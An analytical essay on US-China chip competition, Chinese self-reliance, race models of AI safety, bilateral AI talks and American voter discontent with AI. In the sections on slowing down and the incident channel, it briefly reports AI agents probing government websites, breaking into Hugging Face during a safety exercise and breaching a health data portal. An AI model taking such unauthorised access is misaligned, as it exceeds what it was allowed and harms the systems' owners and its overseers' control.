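Kyle Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony to a congressional committee, traces China's chip programme back several decades. The country's two largest foundries, which make chips that other companies design, date from the boom. Hua Hong began in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000. The more ambitious plans came later:

| Year | Chinese policy | Money or target | US chip restrictions by then |
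|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | National chip plan and main investment fund | Lead every major part of the industry by 2030 | No broad controls |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025 | 70% of chips home-made by the end of 2025 | No broad controls |
| 2017 | AI development plan | AI throughout industry and public services | No broad controls |
| 2024 | New phase of the fund; order to telecom operators | $47.5 billion; no foreign chips in networks by 2027 | Broad controls since 2022 |
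| 2026 | Five-year plan for 2026–30 | "Extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls | Broad controls, with some sales allowed |

The plans of 2014 and 2015 followed the first fall in the growth rate, as one would expect if slower growth made Beijing more competitive. They also came too early for broad American chip controls to have caused them. However, China's economy was several times larger in 2014 than in 2000, so the government could afford plans that were once out of reach. Growing wealth and slowing growth would both have led to bigger plans at about this time.

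*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that China has put $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014–15. That is nearly three times what the American CHIPS Act authorised, but it averages only about $13 billion a year. By Chan's figures, Alibaba alone plans to invest about $18 billion a year in AI. The chip programme therefore doesn't look like a desperate gamble by a government running out of money.

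Slow growth probably matters more for how China wants to use AI. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are less interested in building a machine with human-level general intelligence than in spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. The latest five-year plan and a new $138 billion venture capital fund both give priority to "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A country that can no longer rely on debt-funded construction has good reason to want more productive factories. Ding would also recommend this approach, since he thinks widespread use of a technology matters more than inventing it.

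Replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones can conflict with growth. Chinese AI chips are still well behind Nvidia's best, so a company that has to buy them gets less computing for its money. A government concerned only with this year's output would let its companies buy the best chips available. Beijing might hope that the chip industry itself will become a source of growth, but that growth would take years to make up for the cost to the industries that use chips.

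### Why buyers changed their minds

Government money had little effect at first. CSIS reports that Chinese-made equipment made up only about 10–15% of China's chipmaking equipment market before the broad controls, despite state support since 2014. Officials had also pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but most preferred foreign ones because they worked better.

The controls changed this calculation. Suppose a foreign machine is worth 10 a year to a factory while its maker provides parts and servicing, and nothing after a cut-off. A Chinese machine is worth 7 in either case. If the manager puts the chance of continued supply at 90%, the foreign machine is the better choice, with an expected value of 9. At 60% its expected value falls to 6, and the manager should buy the Chinese machine even though it has not improved. This is Copeland's argument about trade expectations applied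 to a single company. Each sale also gives the Chinese manufacturer money and experience to improve its next machine.

Chan thinks two waves of American policy pushed the programme "into high gear". In the first, the Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and prevented ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits. The second was the Biden administration's controls of 2022 and 2023. The first wave may have alarmed officials, but CSIS found that Chinese equipment makers' market share was still low in 2021. Most of China's chip factories could still buy almost everything they wanted. The 2022 rule threatened the whole industry, and buyers then began to switch to Chinese equipment.

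From 2014 to 2021, China had slower growth, large subsidies and an official target, yet its factories bought few Chinese machines. They bought many more after the controls arrived, which is good evidence that the controls mattered. But the increase probably overstates their effect, because a new machine takes years to develop, and some that sold well in 2025 must have come from research that Beijing had paid for much earlier. The Korean news report *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) adds that a worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment has also led Chinese buyers to local suppliers.

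CSIS also links the controls to a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022. This link is less convincing because the controls came only in October, when the chip industry was already in a slump.

Many American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales to China were still rising because the chip industry there was growing so fast. But they thought sales would have grown considerably more if Chinese chipmakers had not been redesigning their production lines to avoid American machines.

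### How much China has replaced

These are the best available figures for the Chinese-made share of what China buys or uses:

| Product | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold in China | At most 10% before 2023 | At least 47% in the first half of 2026 |
| Chipmaking equipment, by sales | 10–15% before the broad controls | 23% in 2025 |
| Chipmaking equipment, by machines installed | 25% in 2024 | 35% in 2025 |

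For chips of all kinds, China supplied about 30% of its own consumption in 2025, according to CSIS. The target was 70%.

By sales, China missed its 2025 target of a 30% share for domestic equipment. According to the Korean report, Chinese suppliers made 35% of the machines in Chinese factories but received only 23% of the money spent on new equipment that year. The most expensive machines are still foreign. CSIS treats the 35% figure as a market share and so concludes that China beat the target.

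The rise from 25% to 35% in a single year is also suspiciously fast if it refers to every machine in use. If factories with 100 machines, 25 of them Chinese, added 20 more during the year, 17 of the new ones would have to be Chinese to reach 35% (42 of 120). That is possible if most were cheap, but the figure may cover only machines installed during the year. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives the same percentages, and its wording could be read either way.

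The research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia had 34% of the market and Huawei 28%, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Four other Chinese companies had 19% between them, bringing the Chinese total to 47%. The remaining 19% included smaller Chinese makers, so the domestic share was probably above half. Forecasts of that share vary widely. CSIS cites a projection of 50% for 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a much higher one. IDC's count is closer to the lower figure.

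Chinese companies gained share partly because Nvidia's shipments fell. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. If it had still shipped about 1.2 million and all other companies' shipments had been the same, the five Chinese companies' share would have been about 37% instead of 47%. But Huawei also grew quickly, with shipments rising from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Even Nvidia's reduced total is hard to reconcile with claims that it had lost the Chinese market. IDC did not specify which models it counted or whether it included smuggled chips.

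A chip count also weights weak and powerful chips equally. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) distinguishes between the number of chips and their use in the most demanding work. Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them into a single system, which uses more electricity than comparable American equipment.

Chinese suppliers have done best with the easier steps in chipmaking. CSIS reports that they provide 40% of the equipment for etching circuits and depositing thin layers of material. China also has about half the world's capacity for making older kinds of chips. But without EUV machines, SMIC has to make advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes with older equipment, which raises costs and ruins more of the chips. Engineers in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine using parts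 from old ASML models, though Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

The best explanation for the direction of China's policy is therefore its older ambition for self-reliance, and for companies' decision to begin cooperating, American controls. Slow growth may have made officials more enthusiastic, but neither the programme's timing nor its costs suggest that slow growth was the main cause.

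### The H20 and an insult

An episode in 2025 is a small test of whether nationalism drives China's chip policy. In July, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". He also dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, Fortune (2025) reported. Chinese regulators found his remarks "insulting" and discouraged companies from buying the H20, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The cyberspace regulator, the main planning agency and the industry ministry reportedly took part.

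Lutnick's insult seems, at most, to have affected how hard officials pushed that summer, because the pressure began before his remarks and continued long after them. The order to remove foreign chips from telecom networks dated from 2024. When Trump approved sales of the much better H200 in December 2025, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to CSIS. Companies still needed permission to import Nvidia chips in 2026.

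Lutnick had also described a strategy. Even an official with no national pride could have concluded from the word "addicted" that Washington wanted to keep China dependent, perhaps to be able to cut off supplies later. It is therefore unclear from the reported anger whether officials were responding to the insult or to the strategy.

Security is another explanation. On 31 July China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security flaws in the H20. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) noted that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking functions. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that Nvidia denied its chips had "backdoors" or let anyone control them remotely. It adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

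The worry was reasonable, given what the lawmakers were proposing. But a chip with a backdoor would be just as dangerous if officials considered it necessary to buy, so the later exception for necessary purchases suggests that security was not their only concern. They may also have accepted the risk where no Chinese chip met the need.

Support for domestic chip makers fits the whole episode better. Chinese technology companies were reluctant to give up Nvidia's products for weaker ones, as TechRadar reported, so Huawei and its competitors needed official help to win these customers. According to Fortune, Chinese pressure had probably helped persuade Trump to allow the sales. Beijing might have wanted the option of buying American chips without letting its developers depend on them, which would explain why it sought the sales and then discouraged them.

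Chan considers a shortage of computing power one of the main limits on Chinese AI developers, so with this policy Beijing gave up some progress in AI to get a stronger chip industry later. That choice reflects techno-nationalism much more than a burst of patriotic anger.

### Why China held back in November 2026

When Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips on 16 November 2026, Beijing had an easy way to retaliate. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States was due to end on 27 November. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* points out that Beijing could have restored the ban without announcing anything new by letting the suspension expire. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips and military equipment.

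On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later it extended its suspension of some export controls on dual-use items until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Vague threats like the first statement have an advantage at home, since Weiss and Dafoe found that Chinese respondents approved of tough talk even when no action followed.

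The extension was a limited concession. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and that a ban on sales to American military users remains. Licensing lets China slow deliveries quietly. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reported that American officials had complained earlier in November that rare-earth magnets were arriving more slowly than they expected.

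Beijing was nonetheless much more restrained than in October 2025, when it answered the American affiliates rule with sweeping controls on rare earths. China's growth was slowing and it controlled these minerals on both occasions, so neither factor alone explains the difference. But the November rule was less provocative than the affiliates rule, and retaliating this time would have put a truce at risk.

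Several analysts point to Xi's political calendar. Observers expect him to win a fourth term as leader at the Communist Party congress in October 2027. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that this gives him "a high incentive to keep bilateral relations stable", according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). Xi was also purging members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. On the day of the mineral announcement, the authorities began investigating the fourth member to fall in the current political cycle. In Zhang's statistical study, purges and other elite unrest were associated with more military disputes, but here purges coincided with restraint. This is the opposite of what diversionary theory would predict, though it is only one case and chip policy is not a military dispute.

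China also had a lot to lose economically. On 25 November Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned it could rise to 40% if trade talks collapsed. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* predicted that the threat would influence how Beijing responded to the chip restrictions. The proposal came a day after the mineral extension, so it can't have caused the extension, but the American tariff investigation was already public. Beijing's first reply was again mild, with the Commerce Ministry only reserving the right to act. According to Xu (2026), in *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*, Beijing had likewise condemned other American tariffs in July without immediately retaliating.

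The third reason is Xi's relationship with Trump. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in a syndicated report on NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls. Chinese officials could see that the November rule came from a divided administration, so punishing the whole US government might have alienated its most sympathetic member. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected more trouble after the new Congress took office in January, because Democrats wanted stricter chip controls. But Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, warned against expecting friendly summits to change Washington's basic decision to compete.

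Some observers also linked the extension to Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang, who had long argued for selling chips to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang returned but may have announced it early to send Trump a message. The Straits Times found no evidence of a connection.

Waiting had practical advantages too. Nobody yet knew how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, and Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing would judge it by the harm to Chinese companies. That harm will be uneven. The day after the rule's release, shares in the AI developer MiniMax fell as much as 6.5%, while SMIC's rose as much as 9% because investors expected more demand for Chinese-made chips. That demand would help Beijing make China more self-reliant in chips.

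These explanations mostly support the view that governments hold back when confrontation would be damaging to them. The tariff threat resembles the fear of retaliation that Davis and Pelc found in trade policy, and Chinese exporters are the kind of constituency that Solingen expects to favour calm. But the potential damage from confrontation mattered more here than slow growth, since a 40% tariff would also have hurt a Chinese economy growing at 10% a year. The view that trouble at home makes states more aggressive fits this case least well, because China had slower growth, a purge and a new American provocation, and still chose to wait.

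Beijing showed restraint in retaliating but kept working to replace American technology. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said the priority was to "wean the country off the US within the next two to three years". That period would end after the 2027 party congress and around the end of Trump's term. By then, Beijing could have fewer political reasons to avoid a confrontation and, if Chinese chips improve as planned, less to fear from American export controls.

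## What hostility between states does to the safety and pace of frontier AI

A company that spends six months testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour gives its competitors six months to catch up. If domestic problems make states more hostile to each other, the companies they support may feel more pressure to test less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, in which hostility is one of four quantities that determine the danger.

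### A model of cutting corners

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise a disaster occurs, which is equally bad for every team.

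The larger the spread of capability among the teams, μ, the more skill matters. Cutting safety seldom changes who wins when μ is large, but a slight cut in safety can decide the race when μ is small and the teams are close in skill.

Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

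Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. If every team has chosen the same *s*, one of them might consider cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's win, which improves its payoff by *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
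- It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

The team will cut its safety as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The gain shrinks as *s* falls, and the two are equal when

*s* = μ/(*ne*).

Safety can't exceed 1, so teams take every precaution if μ is at least *ne*.

With two teams, a μ of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.4/(2 × 0.4), or 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Doubling enmity to 0.8 halves safety to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster to 75%. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the teams would be completely safe.

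Higher enmity also leaves the teams worse off by their own standards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and adds up what each team can expect from its own wins and its rivals' wins. In this example, the total falls from 0.40 to 0.15 as enmity rises. Of that drop, 0.10 comes from the teams' greater resentment of a rival's success and 0.15 from the greater danger of the race. A windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits, would make losing less painful and so have much the same effect as lower enmity.

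### More information, more danger

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For the same two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 75% |
| Only their own | 81% | 85% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak loses little by skimping on safety, because the added risk matters only if it wins, and it rarely does. Stronger teams then have to cut their own safety precautions to stay ahead of it.

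When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts safety just enough to deter the team behind it from trying to overtake. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and has safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to that team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.5 when enmity is 0.4, and only 0.25 when it is 0.8.

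This formula helps explain why people who worry about AI safety disagree over export controls. If chip controls double the American lead and change nothing else, safety doubles, but if they also double enmity, safety stays the same. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued for strict chip controls in January 2025 partly because he wanted democracies to keep a lead. Someone could accept the same model and still oppose the controls because they expect a larger effect on enmity.

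Nationalist politics would mostly raise enmity (*e*), because it encourages people to regard a rival's success as their own country's loss. Techno-nationalism could also raise the number of teams (*n*) if more countries insist on having their own AI. When no team knows its own or any rival's capability, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, even if enmity stays at 0.4. The model does not include recessions. A recession might reduce the danger by bankrupting some teams, or increase it if the survivors spend less on testing.

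The model also leaves out governments and any commercial benefit from safety, and its teams make a single choice, with no chance to pause, negotiate or inspect each other. Commercial rivalry can reduce safety without any hostility between states, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other as well as with Chinese companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that safety researchers resigned from leading American laboratories in 2024, worried that release dates were taking precedence over safety. Good relations between the United States and China would not have changed those dates much.

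### Whether a shared danger restrains rivals

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe gives rival developers no reason to wait, because a catastrophe would hurt a developer whether or not it had built the system responsible. On this argument, investment theory's usual advice to wait before taking a costly step that can't be reversed fails for AI.

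Suppose that building the AI first is worth 10 to a state and building it second is worth 2. Whoever builds it, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000, which is an expected loss of 50. Going first then has an expected value of 10 − 50, or −40, and going second has an expected value of 2 − 50, or −48. Each state would rather go first, although both would be better off at zero if nobody built the AI.

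The argument holds only if waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. If one side's restraint lowered the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, waiting would be worth 2 − 40, or −38, and would be the better choice. A one-point reduction is enough because the catastrophe is so much larger than the prize. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether a cautious country can make its rival's AI safer, perhaps by sharing safety research or giving the rival less reason to hurry.

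Other models give more reason for hope. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever only if that risk is low. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

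Either result would help only if officials believed the risk was high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also predicts that a race would leave less time and money for alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safer. The results probably differ because the models concern different situations. In a single race without an agreement, a team uses information mainly to judge how much safety it has to give up. Once two firms have agreed to slow down, each needs to know that the other is doing so. Secrecy between the United States and China might therefore be harmless, or even useful, until they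 try to cooperate.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the pressure to race into impatience for the rewards, the harm a developer risks causing others, and the contest with rivals. Hostility between states mainly affects the contest, so better relations would leave some of the pressure in place. How much is uncertain, because nobody can check these models against past AI catastrophes.

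### The race with China as an argument against rules

American companies and politicians have often cited China when opposing AI rules at home. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to override state AI laws and protect companies' access to training data, warning that China could otherwise gain the advantage. Two months later, when asked about pausing AI development, Vice President JD Vance replied that China might not pause.

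Senator Ted Cruz and others made a similar case for a proposal to stop US states from regulating AI for up to ten years. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Since nearly all senators were hostile to China, they evidently didn't think competing with it required giving up state laws on matters such as child safety.

President Trump pursued the same goal that December with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and described the country as in a race with its adversaries. Three days earlier, he had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. Officials hoped the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but if winning the race had been Trump's top priority, he would probably have worried more about the chips than about state laws. The race seems to have been a convenient reason for a policy that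 the companies already wanted.

Some researchers deny that China is in this race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first. Kyle Chan's testimony about Beijing's preference for spreading AI through industry and Chinese companies' spending both support this. Alibaba planned to invest about $18 billion a year, while Amazon planned roughly $100 billion for 2025. Beijing also discouraged its companies from buying the best American chips they could get, which a government desperate to build superintelligence first would not have done. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent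 says*.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their low spending suggests. DeepSeek's founder has said he aims to build AI with human-level general ability, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going beyond that to superintelligence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Low spending can also reflect a shortage of chips to buy.

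Vance's worry about an American pause is partly reasonable, because Chinese companies would probably keep working and narrow the gap. But his argument against a short pause is convincing only if something like a secret Chinese state programme would win a decisive victory in the meantime, and there is little sign of one.

### Calls to slow down

By 2026 some leaders of American AI companies were asking for a slower pace. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. This is roughly what the race models would predict, because a company can let evaluators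 in without falling far behind but needs its competitors' help to slow the whole industry.

Some employees were more alarmed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than them. He urged researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

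The executives' motives are hard to judge. A company near the front might favor an agreement that preserved the current ranking. But companies sometimes slow down without an agreement. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, probed government websites. Embarrassing accidents may slow a company more than fear of a distant catastrophe does.

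Trump refused to add binding limits on AI. At his September summit with Xi, he said he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. But his position is not entirely consistent. A few days after the summit, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits. After meeting Xi again in November, he said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

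### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

The US and China had little earlier cooperation on AI to build on. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but not much followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI (Gong, 2026, *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*). Bessent described a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Neither side gave much detail.

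In September the US and Chinese governments announced that the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, and that they would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Their statements differed mostly in vocabulary, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI".

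China and the United States also counted the meetings differently. China's Commerce Ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had already held the first session and would arrange another by the end of November, as Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported. The American administration described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. More seriously, the White House did not say when the incident channel would open, what would count as an incident, or what each side would have to tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

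Before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In its account of the meeting, China promised in general terms to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

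The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" by itself. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

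Bessent's two phrases would have different effects. If humans must take part in any military decision, a ship's defences could not fire automatically at an incoming missile. A rule covering only major actions would allow that, and perhaps also allow a swarm of small drones to fire automatically. Requiring involvement is also a weak safeguard, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved but may not be able to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

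### What an incident channel would need

The incident channel has a clearer purpose. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might take it for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

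Washington would have to learn about an accident before it could send a useful warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Companies tend to resist reporting rules, and domestic rhetoric about an AI race could help them do so, which would weaken a channel meant to reduce the dangers of that race.

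Experts suggest different thresholds for a warning. Triolo would expect one when an agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan thinks the governments will concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A lower threshold would bring earlier warnings, but governments would also have to admit more often that an American or Chinese company had lost control of its product.

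The channel also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had telephone links for such incidents.

### Whether talks and chip controls can advance together

On 16 November 2026, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips, and three days later Xi and Trump promised to cooperate on AI. Bessent, whose department had helped write the restrictions, leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China. He saw no contradiction between the restrictions and the promise to cooperate, and said that requiring a human in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

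The Cold War partly supports this argument. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons in 1972 and 1987, all while the Western embargo on advanced technology remained in force, which shows that an embargo doesn't prevent two enemies from cooperating where both fear the same accident.

The United States and China can agree on some AI safety measures more easily than others. An agreement to warn each other about a runaway agent would not reduce either country's capability, so China can accept one while it is behind. A limit on training more powerful models would be harder to accept, because it could leave China permanently in second place. Chip controls make such a limit even harder to accept if they widen the gap. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but that an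 arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. McGuire thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

Verifying such a limit would also be difficult. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. Tracking features in chips might help, but Chinese regulators have already treated these features as a possible security flaw. China will find it hard to trust a device built to enforce an embargo when the same device is used to verify an agreement.

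The dialogue's place in government is another weakness. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that separate meetings on chip exports would create a better atmosphere for discussing AI risk. But the two governments put the dialogue under their trade talks, with the same two officials in charge of both. This gives the dialogue access to people with authority but also exposes it to every quarrel over tariffs. Beijing has suspended safety talks over other disputes before. In July 2024, for example, it halted nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

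It did not do so after the November chip rule, perhaps because talking to Trump seemed the best way to prevent further controls. That reason could soon disappear. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, the incident channel could close before either side has used it.

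## Economic discontent about AI itself

In 2026 many Americans blamed AI and the companies building it for their economic troubles. Theories that trace international rivalry to domestic discontent usually assume that voters will blame a foreign country. These voters opposed data centres at the ballot box in dozens of towns, and some of the candidates they elected to Congress want to pause AI development. But AI investment was also supporting the economy, so a government could hardly satisfy them without risking a slump.

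### A defeat without a recession

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to The Business Times' *What the US midterms mean for the economy* (2026). One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where the party had last won in 1932, as Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

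Prices were the main issue for voters. The Korea Times' *US inflation runs hotter than expected* (2026) describes a survey of 100,000 voters in which about nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote. About two-thirds blamed Trump's policies for higher costs. Petrol cost 37% more in October than a year earlier, mostly because of the US and Israeli war with Iran.

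By other measures the economy was doing well:

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Growth, July–September | 4.3% annual rate, the fastest in three years |
| Unemployment, November | 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier |
| Jobs, September–November | Up by an average of 47,000 a month; down 6,000 in November |
| Consumer prices | Up 3.7% in the year to September; about 4% to October by one estimate |
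| Hourly pay | Up 3% in the year to November |

The October inflation figure is an estimate because a government shutdown in 2025 left no prices for comparison (CBS News, *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows*, 2026). Growth had slowed to an annual rate of 0.2% at the end of 2025 before it recovered (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

The job losses in November surprised economists, who had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But retirements and Trump's immigration crackdown have shrunk the workforce so much that the economy needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports that new claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in more than 57 years.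 The United States was therefore not in a recession, though pay was rising about a percentage point more slowly than prices.

Many statistical studies of diversion measure hard times by economic growth. A researcher using that measure would count November 2026 as good times for the president, even though voters were punishing his party over the economy that month.

### The votes on data centres

The figure in The Standard that voters restricted data centres in 46 of 47 local ballots is correct only for 2026 as a whole. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 measures on 3 November, 40 of which went against data centres, and six earlier in the year, all of which went against them. Other trackers listed between 45 and 47 measures for election day alone because they disagreed about what to include.

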